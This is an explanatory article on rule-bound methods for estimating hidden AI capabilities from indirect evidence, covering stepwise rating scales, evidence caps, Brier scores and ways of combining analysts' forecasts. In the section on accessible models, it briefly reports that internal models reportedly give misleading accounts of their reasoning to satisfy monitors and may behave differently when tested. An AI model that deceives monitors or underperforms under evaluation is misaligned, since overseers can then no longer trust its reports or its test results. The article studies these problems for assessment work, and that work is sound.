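# Rule-bound methods for estimating hidden AI capabilities from indirect evidence

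## What is hidden, what can be seen, and what a rule-bound estimate is

Estimating a hidden AI capability means judging what an AI system can do when the analyst cannot run it or cannot trust the results of running it. Governments face this problem when they assess a rival state's progress, and safety researchers face it when they want to know what a company is using internally. Analysts then rely on indirect evidence, such as the computing power a developer has bought, the specialists it has hired, its releases, and what its staff tell reporters. Rule-bound methods limit analysts' discretion in interpreting this evidence by fixing in advance what counts as evidence, what rating a given body of evidence earns, and how to combine several analysts' ratings. Most of the evidence on whether these methods help comes from psychology, intelligence analysis and geopolitical forecasting, and very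 little comes from work on AI.

"Capability" means what a system can do when someone uses it as well as they realistically could, which may be much more than it did on any one occasion. A capability is hidden if the person estimating it cannot test it, or if testing has not revealed it. This definition covers four different situations.

### Four situations

The most familiar case is an unreleased model inside a known company. Developers finish training a model and then spend weeks or months preparing it for customers, while their own staff already use it. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December 2024 and released four months later, and estimates that such undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. Later accounts suggest a bigger gap. More than two dozen sources told Mills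 (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. Her sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify the size of the gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model takes a leading company more and more effort and brings it less and less benefit once the model's main use is to help build its successor. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth thought companies would deploy them publicly.

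METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) showed how much unreleased models can change an estimate of AI progress. METR is a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Anthropic had let it examine internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single number that summarises many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models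 rule that explanation out. An outsider who knew everything about the released models could therefore have reasonably reached the wrong conclusion.

A foreign or rival developer's model is often easier to access, at least in part. An analyst may be able to run the models the developer has published, and sometimes download them, but cannot tell how close they come to the developer's best. Estimates disagree even for published models. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if its developers could not closely follow the American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Mozilla estimate of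 three to six months and suggests that the gap could reach nine. It also gives the leading American and Chinese models scores of 65 and 47 on one composite index, a difference of 28 percent.

These figures do not strictly contradict one another, because they measure different things. Some are benchmark percentages and others are numbers of months, and Mozilla was estimating the lag of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from any country. People would have to agree on what the figures estimate before they could average them or say which was nearest the truth. A comparison of released models also leaves out whatever either side is holding back.

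When a project is secret, the analyst does not even know that there is a system to assess, so she has to begin with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Epoch was looking for large, visible sites, so a determined search would do better. Still, about 3.4 million chips belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. Satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 high-end chips) but may miss smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts as clues, but says inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that is underwater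 or otherwise hidden and well guarded.

Finding the building that houses a model does not reveal what the model can do. For that, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on spies, whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and interviews, and it acknowledges that a secret internal system is harder to monitor than a released one. Safe Superintelligence, the company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, falls between a secret project and an ordinary developer. Its existence is public, but it has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute concludes that the US government has no view into it.

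The last case is an accessible model that does not show all it can do. The evaluator may have failed at elicitation, the researchers' term for bringing out a model's full performance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around a model, can significantly affect performance even when the model stays the same. More troublingly, the model may behave differently because it is being tested; Mills's sources describe internal models that give misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy monitors. Either way, tests mostly err by underestimating the model, since it may be able to solve a problem it failed once. Solving a hard problem does show capability, provided the model worked unaided and had not seen the answer.

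### Direct evaluation and indirect evidence

Direct evaluation means running a system on tasks and scoring the results. Indirect evidence is observable traces from which someone infers a capability, such as computing power, hiring, releases, statements and leaks. Whether evidence is direct or indirect depends on the observer's access. Anthropic's staff can run their unreleased models. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR received benchmark scores for those models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Readers of METR's published account have less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details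 could help other developers go faster.

Companies could help third parties make better predictions about internal models without giving them access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish, among other things, internal models' benchmark results and computational resources, and say whether those models belong to the same family as public ones.

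It would be a mistake to think of direct evaluation as plain observation and of everything else as guesswork. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, treats benchmark performance itself as an indirect indicator, since no instrument reads off capability as a thermometer reads off temperature. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, make the same point with a model borrowed from the testing of people. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error:

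score = true score + random error

The random error averages zero, so repeated testing closes in on the truth. For language models, Jo and Wilson argue, the equation lacks a term. A model's success also depends on how the question happens to be worded:

score = true score + effect of wording + random error

Running the same questions again does not remove the middle term, the bias from wording. With one fixed wording, nobody can separate that bias from the true score, because a model that is five points better would produce the same results if the wording lowered its score by five more points. Jo and Wilson therefore reword each question many times and average the results. When they tried this with seven small open models on eight tasks, 38 of the 56 combinations showed a systematic gap between the original benchmark and the reworded versions, by as much as 15 percentage points. The gaps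 were positive for some models and negative for others, with no evident pattern. Those models had at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, but the experiment also found bias in GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time. So an analyst needs a theory to infer capability from behaviour even when she has access to the system. Without access, she needs a longer chain of inference, and if her evidence is a leak, she cannot reword the questions and run them again.

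### Bias, noise and the Brier score

Jo and Wilson's two kinds of error, bias and noise, occur wherever people make estimates. Bias is error that points the same way on average across judgements, and noise is scatter between judgements that should agree. Suppose three analysts independently rate a hidden model 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it later emerges that the model deserved a 6. Their ratings are 2 points too low on average, which is bias, and the differences between them are noise.

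The errors are −3, −2 and −1. Their squares are 9, 4 and 1, which average about 4.67, and this is the mean squared error. It splits exactly in two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The average reading is 4, two below the truth, so bias² is 4. The readings differ from their average by −1, 0 and +1, and the mean of the squared differences is about 0.67, which is noise². Together they add up to about 4.67, the mean squared error. Bias² and noise² add up to the mean squared error for any set of readings, because each error is the reading's difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. When we square and average the errors, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average always sum to zero.

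In this example, most of the error is bias. Averaging the analysts' readings gives 4, with a squared error of 4, which removes the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Anyone can measure noise by comparing several analysts' answers, but measuring bias requires ground truth, meaning the fact itself, known independently of the estimates. For a hidden capability, ground truth may arrive years later or never, and in the meantime three analysts who agree perfectly could all be wrong by the same amount. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, which a government worried about a rival's cyberweapons might well not accept.

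Analysts often give probabilities instead of ratings, and the usual measure for these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives a 90 percent chance that a rival's unreleased model can find a certain class of software flaw, 60 percent that it can run a week-long project unaided, and 20 percent that it can design a working chip. If the first claim proves true and the other two false, her score is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.14, with most of it coming from the 60 percent estimate. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25.

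### What the rules fix, and where the idea came from

An analyst using free judgement reads whatever she can find, weighs it as she sees fit and states a conclusion. A rule-bound method fixes three things before she sees the case: which evidence counts, how evidence maps to ratings, and how to combine separate readings (aggregation). The ratings usually come from a stepwise scale, an ordered set of levels with a written description of each. She still has to judge whether a particular leak is credible or a particular description fits, but another analyst can see where she made each judgement and dispute it.

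Rules mainly reduce noise. If the three analysts above had worked under a rule that allowed no rating over 4 unless an outsider had watched the system complete a whole task, and the rest of the evidence had earned a 4, all of them would have answered 4. Their noise would have fallen to zero, but their mean squared error would have fallen only from 4.67 to 4, because the rule gives a system a low rating when its developer is secretive. A rule that assumed every developer was a fixed amount ahead of its public models would instead overrate any company that was holding nothing back. Whether a rule reduces bias depends on its content and on whether anyone has checked it against cases with known answers.

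The case for binding experts to rules goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he gathered about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as success in training or relapse into crime. In all but one, the formula did as well or better. Meehl also supplied the standard objection. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. AI analysts can fairly say that such exceptions are common in their field, but Meehl saw that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find exceptions too often.

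Meehl's formulas needed records of past cases, and many military questions had none. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method for such questions at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. Experts answer separately, receive anonymous feedback on the group's reasoning, and answer again over several rounds. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest by the end. Noise had fallen greatly, but nobody could tell whether bias had changed, because there was no ground truth to check the estimates against.

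American intelligence agencies' rules for estimates began with a concern about wording. Sherman Kent, who oversaw national estimates at the CIA, recalled in 1964 that his colleagues had agreed to write of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When he asked them what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. After the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required common analytic standards, and the directive that now sets them defines "likely" as a probability between 55 and 80 percent. It also requires analysts to describe their sources and consider alternatives. But analysts still decide for themselves how much a given piece of evidence should change their estimate, which is the central step.

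None of this work concerned AI, and no standard method exists for estimating a hidden AI capability. Even direct evaluation lacks agreed units; Perrier calls it "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Companies also have trouble assessing their own models, despite having full access to them. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and people's poor calibration when answering such surveys. Six months later, METR's own assessment included informal staff polls in which users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The assessment also used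 benchmark scores and interviews, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders have less evidence to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those deployed internally, and that what companies disclose is limited and inconsistent. Any fixed list of required evidence will therefore have missing items, more for some developers than for others, and a method must state in advance how it will rate them.

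## How a stepwise scale turns evidence into a rating

On the simplest stepwise scales, an analyst picks the highest level whose written description, or anchor, fits what she knows. Stricter scales also set a minimum standard of evidence for each level and cap the rating when the evidence is weak, even if it points to a high capability. Designers can also limit how far one new piece of evidence may move a rating, so that a single leak cannot move a model from the bottom of the scale to the top.

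### Levels and anchors

Military and police analysts have long graded raw reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence introduced around the time of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. Each report gets a letter for its source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for its content, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for judging. It makes sense to grade source and content separately, because an honest engineer can pass on a false rumour about a model and a habitual exaggerator is sometimes right. The F grade also distinguishes a first-time leaker, who has no record, from a source with a bad one.

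The code's grades are loosely defined, though. B stands for a "usually reliable" source, but the code doesn't specify how often a source must be right to qualify. The code also covers only the report, so an analyst with a B2 report about a rival's model still has to decide what level of capability it supports.

American intelligence analysts have more precise anchors for their conclusions. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires them to express likelihood in one of two parallel sets of seven terms. One set is "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent), "very unlikely" (5 to 20), "unlikely" (20 to 45), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55), "likely" (55 to 80), "very likely" (80 to 95) and "almost certain" (95 to 99). With enough past judgements, anyone can check whether the events that an agency called "likely" happened between 55 and 80 percent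 of the time.

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst may think it likely that a rival's model can find a certain kind of software flaw, but have low confidence because she has only one source. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it, and the 2007 version of the directive told analysts to state their confidence and the basis for it.

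The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has built scales that describe what AI systems can do, which neither of the previous instruments does. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine of these scales, covering domains from language to robotics, with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

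On the language scale, a level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings and shows some problem solving and logic. A typical task is scoring essays. A level 4 system also interprets context well and handles many more languages, including some with little training data. The OECD placed the most advanced language models at roughly level 3. It fixed its ratings in November 2024, so they are now more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current models.

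The OECD's anchors bundle several abilities into one level, which makes a system hard to rate when it has only some of them. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. On problem solving, the OECD found that language models could take problems in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but were closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. Two analysts could reasonably give such a model different ratings unless the scale had a rule for mixed cases, such as taking the lowest level.

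The OECD also uses expert judgement where formal tests are missing, as they are for much of creativity and social interaction. A reader who sees only a level 3 rating cannot tell whether it rests on years of benchmarks or on expert judgement.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, deal with bundling by scoring 18 kinds of demand separately. They score tasks first, then systems. Each demand runs from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks as anchors for each level. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle in which a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although someone has since moved it. The puzzle might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used these scales to score 16,108 test questions. Systems' abilities are scored on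 the same scales, so one can predict that a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4.

Outsiders could use this idea, because leaks about a hidden model often describe a task it completed, and an analyst can rate the task without access to the model. She would also need to know how common the task is, since the model may have memorised the answer, and how easily someone could guess it. Zhou and colleagues score these two details separately, and leakers tend to leave them out.

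### Evidence that limits the rating

None of these scales ties the level to the strength of the evidence behind it. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that does, for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The scale rates how well developers have engineered an agent, for example whether it stops when it gets stuck in a loop, rather than the capability of the underlying model. But its way of handling evidence would carry over to hidden capabilities.

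Three language models act as judges, reading documentation and code and rating up to 40 features of the agent from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The median becomes the rating. Each rating also gets an evidence grade, which is determined by the source of the supporting evidence, not by the judges. Documentation is graded E1, code E2, the developer's own test runs E3 after integrity checks, and a set of tests that anyone can rerun E4. Tests run by the assessor are graded E5a, and tests run by someone independent of both assessor and developer are graded E5b. Automated checks can also set bounds on a rating. For example, if a scan finds a password-like key in the published code, the judges can't give the agent a high rating for protecting secrets.

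The evidence grade affects the result in two ways. It first discounts each rating:

credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit

Documentation has an evidence credit of 0.5, and code usually has 0.7. A weighted average of the credits gives a score out of 100, and every 12.5 points earns one "stripe", up to seven. Whatever its score, an agent can get at most two stripes until someone has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs, and it needs independent testing to get the seventh. In the paper's worked example, an invented agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but gets only two because its strongest evidence is code.

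The cap is the safer of these two devices. Under the discount, a feature that earns the top rating from documentation alone gets a credit of 0.50, more than the 0.47 given to a feature rated 2 that the judges found in the code. Under the cap, documentation alone cannot earn an agent more than two stripes. Caps are therefore the better choice for rating hidden models, since claims about unreleased systems are easy to make.

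Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public agents without running any of them, so none could get more than two stripes. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen files they needed. For these, the method gives a range and uses the lower end as the headline result. This is a reasonable way to treat missing evidence, but the researchers adopted it after seeing their first results. Under the earlier rules, no agent had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the new rule, nine had zero, 20 had one and one had two.

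The caps also mattered far more than the weights. In 2,000 random variations of the credits, weights and related settings, at most one agent's final level changed. Lowering the rating needed to pass the safety requirement from 2 to 1 changed the final levels of 13 of the 30 agents. Naik and colleagues had set that threshold by their own judgement.

When a second panel of judges rated the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels matched. But when most of the agents had a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. Strict rules had moved much of the discretion from the person who rates the evidence to the person who selects it. For a hidden model, the developer and any leakers make part of that selection.

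Judges also have to support their ratings with quotations. Software confirmed that 4,432 of 4,479 quotations (99 percent) appeared in the files the judges cited. A real quotation may still fail to support the rating. Naik and colleagues planned a blinded audit by independent raters to measure how often that happens, but had not run it when they published the paper. All the judges came from one family of models, and no human rated the agents for comparison.

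*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) measures how far AI systems act on their own initiative. It scores them from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for when someone is using the system and once for when it is idle. Each level from 1 to 5 has a yes-or-no test. To reach level 4 while idle, for example, a system must stay active after someone removes every schedule and outside trigger. Even with carefully defined levels, a second rater is still needed. For each score, Presgraves quotes the test that the system passed and explains why it did not reach the next level. Other raters should do the same, so that readers can see what new evidence would change the rating.

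However, Presgraves did all the rating himself, and he developed Airi, one of the six systems. Airi came first, averaging 3.71 in use and 3.86 when idle, while the next-highest averages were 2.43 and 1.86. He had observed Airi for about eleven months and rated the others mostly from public documentation. He discloses all this and admits that Airi's idle scores depend on a disputed definition. He treats Airi's internal timer as a supply of computing time, but a rater who saw it as a schedule would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 fell to 2, its idle average would drop to 2.14. With only one rater, nobody can tell whether Airi's lead comes from the system or from the person scoring it.

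None of these instruments limits how far one new item may move a rating. Such a limit is easiest to write for probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model has some capability. Then a leak appears that she thinks is 20 times as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't. She multiplies the odds by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, and gets 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If a rule said that no single item could change the odds by more than a factor of 4, she would have to stop at even odds. The rule protects her against forgeries and her own excitement, but it also makes her slow to accept good evidence, so a sensible version would exempt direct evaluation by a trusted tester.

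### A worked rating

Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, has an unreleased model called Heron, and an analyst wants to rate how much software work it can do alone. She uses this scale:

| Level | Work the model completes alone | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes a fault that an engineer has located | The developer's statement |
| 2 | A job that takes an engineer an hour | A public demonstration |
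| 3 | A job that takes a day | Finished work that outsiders can inspect |
| 4 | A job that takes a week | An outsider has watched a whole job |
| 5 | A job that takes a month | Outsiders have set the model their own jobs |

She fixes her other rules before looking at the evidence. She starts the rating at the level of the company's best public model, assuming the new model is at least as good. She gives each item of evidence an Admiralty grade. An item graded below C or below 3 cannot raise the rating, but it can widen the range. Reports with the same origin count as one item. Only a direct test can raise the rating by more than one level.

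| Evidence | Grade | Level it points to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that Northlake's public model completes most hour-long jobs and few day-long ones | A1 | 2 | Rating starts at 2 |
| Supplier records show that Northlake bought 40,000 high-end chips | B2 | None | None |
| An anonymous employee tells a newspaper that Heron does a week's work alone | F3 | 4 | Range extends to 4 |
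| A second newspaper repeats the story, citing the first | F3 | 4 | None, same origin |
| A named Northlake engineer says Heron alone wrote three day-long additions to a public software project, and the project's maintainers confirm that they work | B2 | 3 | Rating rises to 3 |

She rates Heron at level 3, with a range of 3 to 4, because outsiders have inspected day-long work that a named engineer attributes to Heron. She does not award level 4, because no outsider has watched Heron complete a week-long job and the only claim that it can do so comes from one anonymous source.

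Averaging the levels that the items point to (2, 4, 4 and 3) would give 3.25, which counts the anonymous employee twice and matches no description on the scale. The stricter method still leaves room for disagreement. The maintainers can see that the code works, but they have only the engineer's word that nobody helped Heron write it, so another analyst might have given that item a lower grade. If Heron can do a week's work alone, the rating will stay too low until Northlake lets someone watch it work.

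### Why averaging levels misleads

Level 4 is above level 3 and level 3 is above level 2, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. Scales like this are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. An average makes sense only on an interval scale, where every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius.

The choice of numbers can reverse a comparison. If three analysts rate one model 2, 2 and 4 on the software scale and another model 3, 3 and 3, the second model has the higher average, 3 to 2.67. Averaging the working hours in each level's description instead (1 for level 2, 8 for level 3 and 40 for level 4) puts the first model ahead, 14 hours to 8. The analysts' opinions are the same in both calculations, and neither set of numbers is more correct than the other. Presgraves acknowledges this problem in his own averages and says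 the separate scores are more meaningful.

Switching to a measure with natural units doesn't help much. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 293 minutes, and that the next version, Opus 4.6, could complete tasks that take 719. If minutes measured capability, the step between these two versions would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it. In indices that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the spacing between scores depends partly on the mathematical curve the designers choose.

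This objection rules out claims that one hidden model is "twice as capable" as another, and it weakens claims about how fast capabilities are growing. It matters much less for claims that a model can do a particular job, and many of the questions governments ask about hidden models are about that.

One solution is to use the median, the middle reading when the readings are in order. The first model in the example has a median of level 2, or one hour, and the second has a median of level 3, or eight hours, so the second is ahead whichever numbers one uses. But if the analyst who answered 4 was the only one with a good source inside the company, using the median discards what she knew.

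The better solution is to ask for the probability that the model passes a defined threshold. Heron's analyst might give an 85 percent chance that it can do a day's work alone, 35 percent for a week's work and 5 percent for a month's. Probabilities have equal units whatever they describe, so several analysts' answers can validly be averaged. If Heron's actual capability becomes known, the Brier score can measure how accurate each analyst was. The rating also follows from these three figures, since level 3 is the highest level she thinks Heron has more likely than not reached.

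Someone still has to define the threshold precisely enough for a yes-or-no answer. "Can do a week's work alone" doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, on what kind of software, or whether a person may restart it when it crashes. A model that succeeds half the time will pass or fail depending on the required success rate, so the analysts have to agree on that rate before they estimate anything.

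### What rounding costs

If the analyst reports her 35 percent in the directive's terms, her readers learn that it is "unlikely" Heron can do a week's work alone, which could mean anything from 20 to 45 percent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how such terms affect accuracy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and coarsened them to match common verbal expressions, including the terms recommended for intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Defenders of such terms argue that greater precision would be arbitrary, but removing arbitrary detail should have done no consistent harm.

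The Brier score shows where the loss comes from. If an event has a true probability p and an analyst reports r, her expected score is:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so she cannot avoid it. The second comes from rounding. Suppose the true probability is 57 percent and she reports "likely", which a reader takes as the middle of its range, 67.5 percent. Rounding adds 0.011 to an expected score of 0.245, making it about 4 percent worse. The effect can be much larger for rare events. On a scale of five equal steps, a 1 percent chance falls in the lowest step, whose middle is 10 percent, and rounding raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.018, making it 82 percent worse.

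This fits what two of the researchers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in forecasting mass atrocities. Jeffrey Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, and Barbara Mellers said that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Many of the AI capabilities that worry governments most are ones that analysts consider unlikely in any particular model, so a coarse scale would lose the most detail about those capabilities.

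The forecasts in this study concerned world politics and came from a tournament whose organisers scored the answers. Analysts of hidden AI capabilities seldom find out whether they were right, so their 35 percent may contain less information than a practised forecaster's. Even so, adding the number to the words, as Friedman and colleagues recommend, takes little effort. Heron's analyst would write that the model is unlikely (35 percent) to be able to do a week's work alone.

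## How independent readings are combined

When several analysts each give a probability that Heron, Northlake's fictional model, can do a week's work alone, someone has to combine their answers into one estimate. The usual methods are averaging the answers, giving more weight to analysts with good records, and letting the analysts talk and answer again. All three work best when the analysts make different mistakes.

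### Why averaging stops helping

Suppose each analyst's rating misses the truth by a random amount with a standard deviation, σ, of one step on the scale. If the errors are unrelated, high ones tend to cancel low ones, and the average of five ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.45 steps. But people who study a hidden model read the same leaks and news reports, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With n readings:

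variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the readings, which includes σ² once for each of the n readings and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different readings. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this total divided by n².

Each reader's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n readings divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged. With σ at one step, ρ at 0.5 and five readers, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the standard deviation is about 0.77. Twenty readers would reduce the standard deviation to 0.72, but no number of readers would reduce it below about 0.71, the standard deviation for the average of two fully independent readers.

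For any one model, the shared part of the error acts as a bias that cannot be detected from the readings. The readings from the five readers above would typically have a standard deviation of 0.71. Someone who treated them as independent would divide that by √5 and report a standard error of 0.32, less than half the true figure.

The formula also assumes that very large errors are rare enough for the variance to be finite. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts had very fat tails, so huge misses were fairly common. His simulations showed that averages of such errors may never converge, even as more are included. This cannot happen with probabilities or five-level ratings, which have a maximum and a minimum, but it could happen with estimates of a rival's chip count.

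### Counting one leak three times

Shared evidence also causes trouble when a single analyst combines several reports. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance that Heron can do a week's work alone, or odds of 1 to 4, and receives three signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signals are independent, she multiplies the odds by all three ratios:

¼ × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or about 87 percent

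If all three repeat one leak, she should multiply only once:

¼ × 3 = 0.75, or about 43 percent

Most real cases fall between these two. The general rule is to ask how much more probable each new item is under one hypothesis than the other, given the items already counted. A newspaper that copies another would print the story whether or not Heron had the capability, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If two later newspapers each made a weak check of their own, and each report had a ratio of 1.5, the odds would be ¼ × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.69, a probability of about 63 percent.

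In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that simple risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They discuss an alternative, Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a probability attached to each dependence. In such a network, the leak would be a single point with arrows to all three newspaper stories, so the stories could affect the estimate of Heron only through the leak. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. An easier precaution is to write down where each item came from before weighing any of them.

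### Five readings under four rules

Suppose five analysts, working separately, put the chance that Heron can do a week's work alone at 5, 20, 35, 40 and 60 percent. Two of the rules below use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle reading | 35% |
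| Mean | Add the readings and divide by five | 32% |
| Average of log-odds | Convert the readings to log-odds (−2.94, −1.39, −0.62, −0.41 and 0.41), average them (−0.99) and convert back | 27% |
| Push toward 0 or 1 | Multiply that average by 1.5 (−1.48) and convert back | 18% |

An extreme answer affects some rules much more than others. If the lowest reading were 0.1 percent instead of 5, the median would stay at 35 and the mean would fall slightly to 31, but the average of log-odds would fall from 27 percent to 14. An analyst needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 50 to justify moving from 5 percent to 0.1. If she has it, the large drop is appropriate, but if she is careless with small numbers, she has too much influence. An answer of exactly zero would bring the log-odds average to zero even if all the other readings were high.

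The argument for averaging log-odds is that a forecaster who considers an outcome very unlikely lowers the combined estimate more than in an ordinary average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with three possible outcomes. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and another gives them 75, 5 and 20. The ordinary mean is 67.5, 20.5 and 12. Averaging the logarithms gives 75, 15 and 10, because each forecaster has nearly ruled out the other's second choice, which raises the probability of the outcome they both favour.

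Extremizing, or pushing the combined forecast toward 0 or 1, is meant to correct for the failure of averages to add up separate evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 50 percent, find separate pieces of evidence with the same likelihood ratio, and each arrive at 70 percent. Anyone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84 percent, but every kind of average leaves the answer at 70. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal because it does not pool the forecasters' information. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), slightly extremizing an average closely related to the log-odds average is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

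The push can also go the wrong way. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that an average stays too close to the analysts' common starting point because it counts that point once for each analyst. The correction should therefore move the estimate away from that starting point, which may not be 50 percent. If Heron's five analysts all began at 20 percent, their pooled 27 percent means that the evidence was mildly favourable on balance, but the table's last rule lowers the estimate to 18 percent. Multiplying the distance from the starting point by 1.5 instead raises the estimate to 31 percent.

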